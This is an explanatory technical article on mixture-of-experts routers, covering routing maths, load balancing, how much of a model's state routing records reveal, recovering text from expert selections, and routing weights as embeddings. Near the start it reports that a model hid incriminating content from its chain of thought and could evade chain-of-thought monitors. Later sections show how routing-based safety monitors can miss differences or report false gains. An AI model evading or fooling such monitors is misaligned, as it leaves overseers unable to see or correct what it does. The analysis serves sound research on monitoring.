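# Reading a mixture-of-experts model through its router: text embeddings, safety monitoring and their reliability

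## How a router chooses experts, and what can be recorded

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model contains many parallel sub-networks but runs only a few of them on any given piece of text, which reduces computation. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open MoE model from the French company Mistral AI, has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at each step (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). Later models run a smaller share of their sub-networks. Kimi K2 has 384 per layer and runs eight at a time, while GPT-OSS-120B has 128 per layer and runs four (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*).

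A small component called the router chooses which sub-networks process each word or word fragment, and it makes a new choice in every layer. Researchers can log these choices and treat the log as data about the text. Logging takes little extra computation because the model already computes the router's scores when it runs. It requires storage, but no second model or extra pass over the text. Safety is another reason to want a record from inside the model, since neither its answers nor the reasoning it writes out beforehand (its chain of thought) necessarily show what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and could evade chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to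 try.

### The layer, step by step

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers that revise it. The vector between two layers is called the token's hidden state. Mixtral has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

Each layer has two main parts, attention followed by a feed-forward network. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's hidden state, and the feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. In an MoE layer, several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single one, and the router comes just before them. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that the router usually takes only one token's hidden state at that layer as input. Attention has already mixed earlier text into that hidden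 state, so a routing decision about the last token of a prompt can depend on the whole prompt.

Write h for the hidden state that reaches the router and N for the number of experts. The router is a matrix W with one row per expert, and the layer computes:

- router logits: z = Wh
- routing weights: g = softmax(z), that is, gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
- output: y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), where the sum runs over the selected experts only

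Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i. The logits are raw scores, one per expert, and can be any size or sign. The softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. Top-k selection then keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the others, which is where the saving comes from. The model adds y back to the hidden state and hands the result to the next layer. (Real models also rescale the hidden state at several points, which the formulas leave out.)

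If a layer has four experts and a token's logits are (2, 1, 0, −1), the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which sum to 11.48. Dividing by the sum gives routing weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, experts 1 and 2 process the token.

Models differ in how they weight the selected experts' outputs, which affects what can be logged. OLMoE-1B-7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 64 experts per layer and k = 8, takes the softmax over all experts and multiplies each selected expert's output by its weight, without rescaling (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*). In the example, the two outputs would get 0.64 and 0.24, which add up to 0.88. Other models renormalise by dividing each selected weight by the sum of the selected weights, as described in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts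 Language Models* (2025), which gives 0.73 and 0.27. Mixtral gets the same two weights by discarding all logits but the top two and applying the softmax to those. That order goes back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which brought top-k selection to very large networks. Both methods give the same model output, but Mixtral's never computes softmax weights for the unselected experts, so a researcher who wants them has to calculate them from the logits. In what follows, "routing weights" means the softmax over all experts unless the text says otherwise.

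### Load balancing and shared experts

Without a countermeasure, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training and improve, while the others stay weak and so receive even fewer tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this when they trained a model this way. In the first layer, every token initially went to a single expert. A second expert later received some of the tokens, and the rest stayed nearly idle while still taking up memory.

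Load balancing is the usual remedy. During training, developers add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average routing weight of that expert over the batch. With four experts and k = 1, a router that sends every token to one expert with full weight has a penalty of 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. An even spread has 4 × (4 × ¼ × ¼) = 1. OLMoE's developers multiply the penalty by 0.01, so that it nudges the router without swamping the main task of predicting text.

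The penalty pushes every expert towards the same share of traffic, so a log averaged over enough varied text shows nearly equal use of all experts. The useful information is in how the routing of a particular text differs from that average. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the penalty also keeps experts from specialising.

*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) describes another balancing method, which complicates the log more directly. The router adds a correction to each expert's score when it selects experts, to raise the neglected ones, but computes the weights from the original scores. Suppose the corrections in the example are (0, 0, 1.5, 0). The scores for selection are then 2, 1, 1.5 and −1, so experts 1 and 3 process the token, although expert 2 has a larger original weight than expert 3. A researcher who logged only the weights and assumed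 that the top two experts processed the token would wrongly name experts 1 and 2.

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *DeepSeekMoE*, along with smaller and more numerous routed experts. They hoped the shared experts would hold common knowledge and leave the routed ones free to specialise. DeepSeek's models have shared experts, while Mixtral, OLMoE and the Qwen3 models do not. Muennighoff and colleagues tried one and found slightly worse results. Because a shared expert is used for every token, a routing log gives no information about what it computes for a particular text.

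The evidence mostly suggests that experts do not each specialise in a subject, such as medicine or poetry, and that a routing log is not a list of subjects. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral's routing gave nearly the same distribution of experts for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The patterns they noticed were closer to spelling and syntax. Indentation in program code, for example, always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break hidden states down into many small features, took the 20 that best predicted the selection of each expert, and sorted those features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had one subject, its 20 features would share a cluster. They fell into 11.3 clusters on average in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and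 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE, against roughly 16.6 for features picked at random. An expert's features are therefore a little more closely related than random ones, but still cover many unrelated things. Muennighoff and colleagues report that OLMoE's experts lean towards particular domains and vocabulary, which is compatible with this, since an expert can favour program code and also be selected for many other kinds of text. Because the selection of one expert is weak evidence about a text, uses of routing data mostly rely on the pattern across many experts and layers.

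### What goes into a routing record

A routing record is the part of the router's output that someone logs for a text. Two papers may both use the word "routing" but have logged quite different things. The first choice is which step of the router's computation to record, and each step discards some information. The table shows the example token at each step, with k = 2.

| Record | Example token | Different logits that give the same record |
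|---|---|---|
| Router logits | 2, 1, 0, −1 | none |
| Routing weights, all experts | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Weights renormalised over the selected two | 0.73, 0.27 | 2, 1, −6, −9 |
| Selected experts | 1 and 2 | 2, 1, 0.99, −1 |

Converting logits to weights loses only the overall level of the scores, because adding 3 to every logit leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Renormalising the weights also removes the scores of unselected experts, so a reader can't tell whether expert 3 missed selection narrowly or by a wide margin. A bare list of the selected experts loses the margins as well. In the last row of the table, expert 2 beats expert 3 by 0.01, and a tiny change in the hidden state would have swapped them.

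Counts add up selections over many tokens. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and the first goes to experts 1 and 2 and the second to experts 3 and 4. Each expert has a count of one. A prompt whose tokens go to experts 1 and 3 and then to 2 and 4 has the same counts, so counts don't record the order of the tokens or which experts worked together. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this type of record, computing for each language the share of tokens sent to each expert in each layer. The same summary for a single prompt is a routing signature. Its advantage is its fixed length. A signature of OLMoE has 16 layers × 64 experts = 1,024 numbers however long the prompt is, whereas the full weights for a thousand-token prompt come to about a million.

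Which tokens to log is a separate decision. A record of the last prompt token is compact and, through attention, can reflect everything before it, but it omits the earlier tokens' routes. Averaging the weights over all prompt tokens includes every token but blurs them together. If the example has a second token with logits (−1, 0, 1, 2), that token selects experts 4 and 3. The average weights are then about 0.34, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.34, so the two leading experts are 1 and 4, a pair that neither token used. The difference can be large in practice. When Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model for Free*, scored sentence pairs for similarity from DeepSeekMoE-16B's routing weights, the last token reached 61.18 (a rank correlation with reference ratings, out of 100) and the average over all tokens only 46.03. However, their prompt ended by asking for the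 sentence's meaning in one word, which encouraged a summary at the last token, so the last token may be less informative with other prompts.

A monitor can also log the tokens the model generates. It could use prompt tokens to stop an answer before it begins. Generated tokens arrive later and carry information about how the model is handling the request, but they vary from run to run if the model samples them at random.

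The last choice is whether to record one layer or all of them, which matters because routing differs between layers. In Mixtral's first layer, neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert about 14% of the time, barely above the 12.5% expected by chance. In a middle layer, they did so 24% to 28% of the time, depending on the kind of text. Chen and colleagues found that routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B differs most between languages in the early and late layers and least in the middle, so a record of a single middle layer would miss much of that difference. Joining all layers avoids having to choose one but produces a longer vector, with 6,144 numbers for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

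These records include the weight gᵢ but not the expert output Eᵢ(h) that it multiplies, and outputs differ enormously in size. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found three experts among the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B whose largest output values ranged from 430 to 744, while the tenth-largest among all experts was about 12. Removing those three cut the model's average benchmark score from 70.2 to 55.0, while removing experts at random made no difference. How often the router selects an expert is therefore a poor guide to how much that expert matters. The records also don't fully preserve the router's input. In Mixtral, each routing decision takes 4,096 numbers as input and produces eight logits.

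### Comparing and scoring records

An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, so that similar texts have similar vectors. Li and Zhou build one by joining the last token's routing weights from every layer. A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Swapping the first two of the example's weights (0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03) gives a vector whose cosine with the original is about 0.65. Reversing the whole list instead gives a cosine of about 0.17.

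To compare two distributions of tokens over experts, researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the two distributions into a midpoint M and measures how far each lies from it:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ). With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no expert. If one text sends all its tokens to expert 1 and another splits them evenly between experts 1 and 2, the divergence is about 0.31. The inputs have to add up to one, and shares of tokens per expert add up to k, so they need dividing by k first.

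A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each recorded value by a coefficient, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training on labelled examples sets the coefficients. With coefficients of 2 for expert 1, −1 for expert 2 and zero for the others, the example token scores 2 × 0.64 − 0.24 = 1.04, so a probe with a threshold of 1 would flag it. Because a probe is so simple, its success suggests that the information was already fairly easy to extract from the recorded values. If the probe fails, a more complex classifier might still find the information.

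Two measures are common in evaluations of such detectors. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the area is 0.75. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags at a given threshold. In the same example, a threshold of 0.3 catches both harmful prompts but also flags one of the two harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 50%. In daily use, the false-positive rate is often the bigger problem because harmless prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones. A detector with an excellent area under the curve can still have a false-positive rate of 1%, which produces 10,000 false alarms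 per million harmless prompts.

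## How much of the model's state the router reveals

The router computes every number in a routing record from one of the model's hidden states, using a matrix that stays fixed after training. The record can therefore show only the differences between hidden states that the matrix preserves, and the shape of the matrix limits how many there can be.

### The visible and the invisible part

Suppose the hidden state changes from h to h + v. The logits then change from Wh to Wh + Wv. If Wv = 0, they stay the same, and no record made from them can tell the two states apart. This happens whenever v is at right angles to every row of W. The matrix has one row per expert, so its N rows span at most N directions, while the hidden state has thousands. Any hidden state therefore splits into two parts at right angles to each other:

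h = h_visible + h_invisible, where W h_invisible = 0

The visible part lies within the span of the rows and determines the logits on its own.

Routing weights lose one more direction than the raw logits do. Moving all logits equally changes neither the softmax output nor the top-k selection, which depends only on the logits' order, so such a change is visible only in the raw logits. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, count the remaining directions by subtracting the average row of W from every row. This shifts all of a token's logits by the same amount and leaves its routing unchanged. The new rows sum to zero, so each is determined by the others, and together they span at most N − 1 directions. The measured number was exactly 63 for OLMoE, which has 64 experts, and was also one less than the number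 of experts in three other models.

The table applies this limit to four models. The hidden sizes of the last three come from *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026).

| Model | Experts per layer | Size of hidden state | Directions visible in the weights, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 4,096 | 7 (0.2%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 2,880 | 31 (1.1%) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 2,048 | 63 (3.1%) |
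| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 2,048 | 127 (6.2%) |

(Some routers apply a sigmoid to each logit separately instead of a softmax. A constant added to all logits does change those weights, so the limit is N.)

A toy model with two experts and three numbers per hidden state shows all the cases. The rows of W are (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), so a hidden state (a, b, c) has logits b + a and b − a. The first number sets the gap between the logits and hence the weights, the second raises both logits equally, and the third affects neither. The state (1, 0, 0) has logits 1 and −1 and weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The state (1, 5, −20) has logits 6 and 4 and the same weights, although it is more than 20 units away. The state (−0.1, 0, 0) is 1.1 units from (1, 0, 0), but its weights are about 0.45 and 0.55, so the second expert now has the larger weight.

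Unlike the toy model, real models normalise each hidden state before it reaches the router, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. A common method divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, so the original length is lost before routing. A larger invisible part makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks the visible part, and all the logits with it, by more. With normalisation, the toy model's first state would have weights of 0.97 and 0.03 and its second 0.54 and 0.46. The router would still select expert 1 both times, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order. Only the weights, not the selections, can therefore hint at how large the invisible part is.

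Selections also do not reflect small changes in the visible part. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selected set stays the same if every logit moves by less than half the gap between the last expert selected and the first one left out. In the previous section's four-expert example, the logits are (2, 1, 0, −1) and k = 2, so the gap is 1 and changes of less than 0.5 per logit leave the selection unchanged.

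Which directions are visible in the routing depends on training. A direction that all hidden states share can push every token towards the same experts, which raises the load-balancing penalty. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show that the penalty is lowest when a shared direction adds about the same amount to every logit, which has almost no effect on the softmax output. Their proof uses a simplified penalty and assumes small logits, and in real training the penalty competes with the task of predicting text. They found the effect in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with such a penalty, but not in two models that balance their experts by other means. In models trained with the penalty, whatever nearly all tokens have in common is therefore probably hard to read from routing.

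The same researchers compared pairs of tokens from 16 web texts in five models. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar router logits, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes did too. Different routing is therefore good evidence that two hidden states differ, but similar routing is weak evidence that they are alike. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon used nearly identical experts while the model processed them as prompts. Their routes separated only once the model was generating its answer to the question. The researchers suspect that the overlap comes from the fixed format in which gpt-oss starts its answers, since ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which doesn't write out reasoning first, showed no comparable overlap. A monitor that logged only the late layers of gpt-oss-20b during the prompt could easily miss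 a real difference between two prompts.

### Why routing can't beat the hidden state in principle

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful from one token's routing weights at one layer. The router computes those weights from the hidden state that enters it, so the router and classifier together form a classifier on that hidden state that gives the same answers. The best possible classifier on routing weights therefore can't beat the best possible one on the hidden state. The hidden-state classifier may do better because it can also use the part of the hidden state that doesn't affect the routing weights. The argument holds for any collection of layers and tokens, provided both classifiers get the same collection.

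Given unlimited training data, a linear probe on the hidden state does at least as well as one on the router's raw logits. The logits are z = Wh, where h is the hidden state and W is the router's weight matrix, so a probe on them with coefficients c computes c·z = c·(Wh) = (Wᵀc)·h, which is also a linear function of the hidden state.

That guarantee fails for routing weights and selections because softmax and top-k selection aren't linear. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A quantity O equals −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A label is positive 73% of the time when O is −1 or 1, and 50% of the time when O is 0. The prediction of a linear probe on O can only rise or fall as O increases, so the probe does no better than a constant guess. Given O² as well, it can predict the probabilities exactly, even though O² contains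 no information that O lacks. If O is the hidden state and O² the routing weights, routing improves the probe by presenting the same information in a form that a linear probe can use.

Routing weights also have the practical advantage of needing a smaller probe. A linear probe on OLMoE's hidden state has 2,048 coefficients, while one on the same layer's routing weights has 64. With 500 labelled prompts, the larger probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so it easily overfits. The smaller probe would gain less from unlimited data but may do better with a few hundred examples.

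Many comparisons also use routing weights from every layer but the hidden state from only one. The routing weights of all 16 OLMoE layers come to 1,024 numbers, half the size of a single hidden state, so researchers can easily include them all. They then capture properties that are clear in an early layer but faint in a later one. If these combined weights outperform one layer's hidden state, the extra layers may be the reason. The result also depends on which layer the hidden state comes from. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite evidence from models without experts that middle layers have richer representations than the last one, which makes the last layer's hidden state a fairly weak baseline.

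In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) ran a direct comparison that separates some of these effects. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 330 mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 labelled each sentence or clause of its reasoning as one of six activities, such as planning or checking earlier work. Linear probes then predicted the activity from Qwen's internal values at a single token, on problems not used to train them. The score is macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each activity and averages the results over the six. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the most common activity scores 0.096.

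| Input to the probe | Numbers per token | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Router logits, best layer | 128 | 0.608 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Router logits, nine layers | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Hidden states, same nine layers, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |

With one layer each, the hidden state scores five points higher than the router logits, as one would expect from the argument. Nine layers of router logits close the gap. Nine layers of hidden states, compressed to the same size by keeping the directions in which they vary most, do just as well, since the difference of 0.2 points is well within the margin of error. The directions the router uses were therefore about as useful for this task as the high-variance ones, in a fraction of the hidden state's size. Because of the compression, the comparison doesn't show how well nine full hidden states, or 18,432 numbers per token,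 would have done. The hidden states were also taken at the entrance to each layer, before attention, so they weren't quite the vectors that the routers received. All the labels came from one AI judge, with no reported check against human labels.

Routing could add information beyond what the model's output already shows, such as its confidence in an answer, because the router doesn't compute its scores from the output. However, Liang and colleagues show that a probe can appear to improve when given routing data even if routing adds nothing. They took six image classifiers with some form of internal routing and replaced the real labels for right and wrong answers with random labels drawn from a formula that used only the model's confidence, so routing had nothing to add. A small neural network still appeared to gain from routing in 308 of 600 evaluations (51.3%), while a linear probe never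 did.

The cause was an ordinary default in the training software, which kept the version of the network with the best validation accuracy even though the comparison scored how good its probabilities were. When Liang and colleagues instead kept the version with the best probabilities, in otherwise identical training runs, the number of false gains fell from 50 out of 120 to none. In a second implementation, random noise in place of routing produced 80 false gains out of 120, so the false gains had little to do with the routing itself. Most of the models in the wider study route by mechanisms other than experts, and I would not expect the 51.3% to carry over to language models, but the same mistake can occur there. Even the corrected comparison is not conclusive, because it missed a weak real signal in all 20 trials in each of two settings.

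### How many bits the selections can hold

The number of possible expert selections limits how much information a list of selected experts can carry. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts in each layer, which can be done in 64! / (8! × 56!), or about 4.43 billion, ways. Identifying one selection therefore takes log₂(4.43 billion) ≈ 32 bits, or about 513 bits per token over 16 layers. Mixtral selects 2 of 8 experts, so it has only 28 possible pairs, or about 4.8 bits per layer and 154 bits per token over its 32 layers. For comparison, one OLMoE hidden state takes up 32,768 bits at 16 bits per number, although much of that is fine detail that doesn't matter.

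These counts are upper limits, because a model reaches them only if it uses every possible set of experts equally often and the choices in different layers are independent. Load balancing doesn't ensure equal use of every set. Suppose a layer with four experts and k = 2 always selects either experts 1 and 2 or experts 3 and 4, equally often. All four experts get the same share of the traffic, but each choice carries one bit, whereas a choice among six equally likely pairs would carry 2.6 bits.

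gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, so its selections can carry at most about 363 bits per token. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) estimated that they carry 206 bits, based on how often the model selected each set of experts.

Even 206 is too high, because it adds up the layers as if they were independent. In gpt-oss-20b, the early layers' selections convey much of the same information. Labzin and colleagues found a related overlap in four other models. They rotated the visible parts from different layers into a common coordinate system and fitted one linear formula to predict each layer's visible part from the previous layer's. The formula explained 39% to 71% of the variance, depending on the model.

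A harmful-or-harmless label needs only one bit, so the amount of information the router reveals rarely limits a monitor. It matters more whether the directions of the model's state that the router reveals vary with the property being monitored.

### Coarse choices that combine across layers

Ye and colleagues split the hidden states of six MoE models into visible and invisible parts, using about two million tokens of web text, and trained probes on each part to predict the expert with the highest score. Probes on the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time and the next layer's about 35%. Probes on the invisible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 67% of the time and the next layer's 65% to 75%. Information about the language, token identity and position was mostly in the invisible part, especially in the middle layers. Ye and colleagues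 conclude that the visible part is a short-lived control signal, which each layer computes anew from the longer-lasting content in the invisible part.

The 99% follows from the derivation above, because the visible part determines the logits and a probe can copy the router's matrix. The result confirms that the split was done correctly but is little evidence of how the models work.

The 67% figure is more informative. The invisible part does not affect how its own layer ranks the experts, so it can predict the top expert only because it is correlated with the visible part. "Invisible" therefore describes directions in the hidden state, and a fact stored mainly in invisible directions can still be reflected in the routing. Finding a probe direction for harmfulness outside the router's span would not prove that routing carries no information about harm.

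The contrast between 35% and 65% to 75% is harder to interpret because the two parts differ in size. In gpt-oss-20b, the visible part has at most 32 dimensions (the paper keeps the dimension that the softmax ignores) and the invisible part has about 2,850. A part this small would probably predict less even if its directions were chosen at random, and the paper reports no comparison with a random part of the same size. The same objection applies to the results for language, token identity and position. The 35% is also well above the 1% to 3% success rate of picking one of 32 to 128 experts at random, although the paper suggests it is close to nothing.

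Labzin and colleagues compare parts of equal size, though on a different task. In OLMoE, the visible part of one layer explained 50% of the variance in the next layer's visible part, while an equally large set of high-variance directions explained 79% of the variance in the next layer's equivalent set. The high-variance directions recovered only 67% of the selected experts, while the visible part recovered 99.8%. The gap in explained variance supports the claim that the visible part changes faster from layer to layer than the rest of the hidden state. But a single formula works across all layers, which suggests that some of the change is regular.

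The paper's other main claim is about paths, the sequences of top experts that tokens pass through over several layers. One choice among 32 experts is coarse, but nine layers allow 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths. Ye and colleagues recorded paths through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. Tokens on the same path tended to share a meaning across languages. English and Chinese words for exhibitions shared one path, and "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat) shared another. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon took visibly different paths depending on whether it appeared in program code, before a list or in a time of day.

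To find where this structure comes from, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer, separately for the visible part, the invisible part and the whole hidden state, and grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. At least 95% of the groups from each source were interpretable according to an automated rating, but those from the visible part were more varied. Ten tokens sampled from a group included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.4 for the whole hidden state and 1.1 for the invisible part. Groups from the whole hidden state mostly repeated a single word, while those from the visible part contained different words with similar roles.

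This is the best evidence in the paper that routing discards wording and keeps something closer to meaning, and it would help explain why routing weights can work as text embeddings. It has the same gap as the probes, however, since a random 32-dimensional part might also merge different words. The examples of paths are weak evidence of how often a path has a clear meaning. A path through nine layers can also be specific without being useful for a given purpose. For example, harmful and harmless requests about the same subject might share most of their paths.

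### Recovering the text from the selections

Nuriyev and Kulp found that routing retains enough information about wording to recover most of a text's tokens from the expert selections. They ran gpt-oss-20b on web text in chunks of 32 tokens and recorded only which four experts each layer selected, without their weights or order. A small neural network given one token's selections from all 24 layers predicted the exact token 63.1% of the time. A larger network given the selections for the whole chunk at once predicted 91.2% of the tokens correctly. Both networks chose from a vocabulary of about 201,000 tokens.

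The capacity figures make the reconstruction less surprising, because identifying one token out of 201,000 takes at most 17.6 bits, a small share of the estimated 206. The reconstruction is also compatible with most of what Ye and colleagues report. They found that token identity re-enters the visible part in the earliest and final layers, and the reconstruction used every layer. Routing through the middle layers may well reflect a word's role more than its identity, but a record of all the layers contains both.

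Some of the jump from 63.1% to 91.2% probably reflects the predictability of English, since the larger network could use neighbouring tokens to fill in a word that the selections left uncertain. At 91.2%, a chunk still contains about three wrong tokens on average.

The conditions were also favourable because the networks trained on 100 million tokens of text paired with selections from the same model, and the test text came from the same collection as the training text. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test transfer to other models, measure accuracy with only some of the layers, or establish how well the method works on texts of hundreds or thousands of tokens. Replacing some of the selections with random experts lowered the accuracy but did not eliminate the leak. They conclude that operators should protect expert selections as carefully as the text itself, which is a problem for proposals to audit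 prompts through routing to keep their content private.

The result also shows that the small numbers in the table of visible directions can understate what routing reveals. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b exposes about 1% of the directions in its hidden state, yet the selections from all layers together nearly determine the text. Anyone with the exact text and the model can run the model again and compute every hidden state in full. A complete routing record may therefore contain, indirectly, almost everything about how the model processed a prompt. Recovering the text in this case took a large network and 100 million tokens of training data, and a linear probe trained on a few hundred labelled prompts will find only what is easy to read from the visible directions.

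## Routing weights as text embeddings

Researchers can also compare texts by their routing weights, without labelled prompts or a probe. Li and Zhou introduced this idea in October 2024 and gave a talk on it at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

A language model learns to predict the next token, so the last token's final hidden state mostly serves that prediction and may lose other information about the text. Routing weights come from every layer, and Li and Zhou argue that they keep some of what the final hidden state has lost. If so, combining routing weights with the hidden state should make a better embedding than either alone, without fine-tuning (further training of the model for a particular purpose).

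### How the method works

To embed a text, run it through the model once and join the last token's routing weights from every layer into one vector. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B has 24 layers of 60 experts, so its vector has 1,440 numbers. The cosine between two such vectors measures how similar the texts are. The baseline also uses cosine similarity, but its embedding is the last token's hidden state after the final layer, which is the usual way to get an embedding from a language model without further training.

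Li and Zhou combine the two in two ways, which they call MoEE. One is to concatenate the hidden state and the routing weights and take a single cosine. The other is to calculate the two cosines separately and add them:

sim = sim_HS + α · sim_RW

Here sim_HS is the cosine similarity of the hidden states, sim_RW is the cosine similarity of the routing weights, and α sets how much routing counts. The following example uses made-up numbers for a tiny model with two layers, three experts per layer and two-dimensional hidden states.

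| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Routing weights, layer 1 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Routing weights, layer 2 | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |

The hidden states have a cosine of 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.60. The joined routing vectors have six numbers each and a cosine of 0.986. With α = 0.5, the combined similarity is 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.986 = 1.093. This sum can exceed 1, but that doesn't matter in most tests because they use only the order of the scores.

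That order depends on α. Suppose a second pair of sentences has a hidden-state cosine of 0.75 and a routing cosine of 0.60. With α = 0.5, it scores 1.05, so the first pair ranks as more similar. With α = 0.2, the second pair scores 0.87 and the first only 0.80.

Concatenation gives the first pair a cosine of 0.616, almost the same as with the hidden states alone. The hidden states have length 5 and the routing vectors a length of about 1, so the hidden states dominate. The sum sim_HS + α · sim_RW is equivalent to a concatenation that corrects for this. Scaling each hidden state to length 1 and each routing vector to length √α before joining them makes the dot product of two joined vectors equal to the sum. Li and Zhou found that the sum usually beats concatenation, perhaps only because concatenating the raw vectors gives the two parts the wrong relative weight.

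The wording around the text also affects the embedding. *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the one-word prompt mentioned earlier, called PromptEOL ("prompt with explicit one-word limitation"). It puts the text in quotation marks between "This sentence:" and "means in one word:", so the model has to use the last hidden state to predict a word that sums up the text. Without a template, the model uses the last hidden state to predict whatever might come after the text.

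### Results on the benchmark

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is a large collection of datasets for testing embeddings. Li and Zhou report results on six of its task types:

- Classification: sorting texts by a label such as emotion, scored by accuracy.
- Clustering: grouping texts by topic, scored by how well the groups match the true topics.
- Pair classification: deciding whether two texts mean the same.
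- Re-ranking: putting the most relevant candidates for a query first.
- Semantic textual similarity (STS): rating how close two sentences are in meaning, scored by rank correlation with human ratings.
- Summarisation: rating summaries, also scored by rank correlation with human ratings.

The overall score is the mean over the six types, so the eight similarity datasets together count as much as the two clustering datasets. The paper also lists retrieval, the search for relevant documents in a large collection, but reports no results for it. This is a serious gap because retrieval is one of the main uses of embeddings.

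| Model | Prompt | Hidden state | Routing weights | Concatenation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | none | 35.36 | 35.91 | 40.03 | 43.30 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | none | 35.18 | 29.46 | 39.35 | 42.25 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | none | 36.26 | 38.10 | 41.03 | 42.69 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | PromptEOL | 42.30 | 44.01 | 50.42 | 53.28 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | PromptEOL | 51.67 | 42.07 | 51.43 | 55.04 |
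| OLMoE-1B-7B | PromptEOL | 53.72 | 42.38 | 52.73 | 55.16 |

Without a prompt, routing weights score slightly higher than the hidden state in two of the three models, and combining the two as a sum scores six to eight points higher than the hidden state alone in all three. With PromptEOL, OLMoE's hidden state gains 17 points but its routing weights gain only four, so routing weights alone score 11 points lower than the hidden state. Adding them to the prompted hidden state raises its score by 1.4 points. Without training, the prompt therefore improves OLMoE's embeddings far more than adding routing weights does.

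The 1.4-point gain also varies by task. The sum improves clustering by 3.6 points, summarisation by 2.8, re-ranking by 2.1 and similarity by 1.7, but makes classification and pair classification slightly worse. Accuracy with routing alone is particularly low on emotion recognition, at 28.5% compared with 47.5% for the hidden state.

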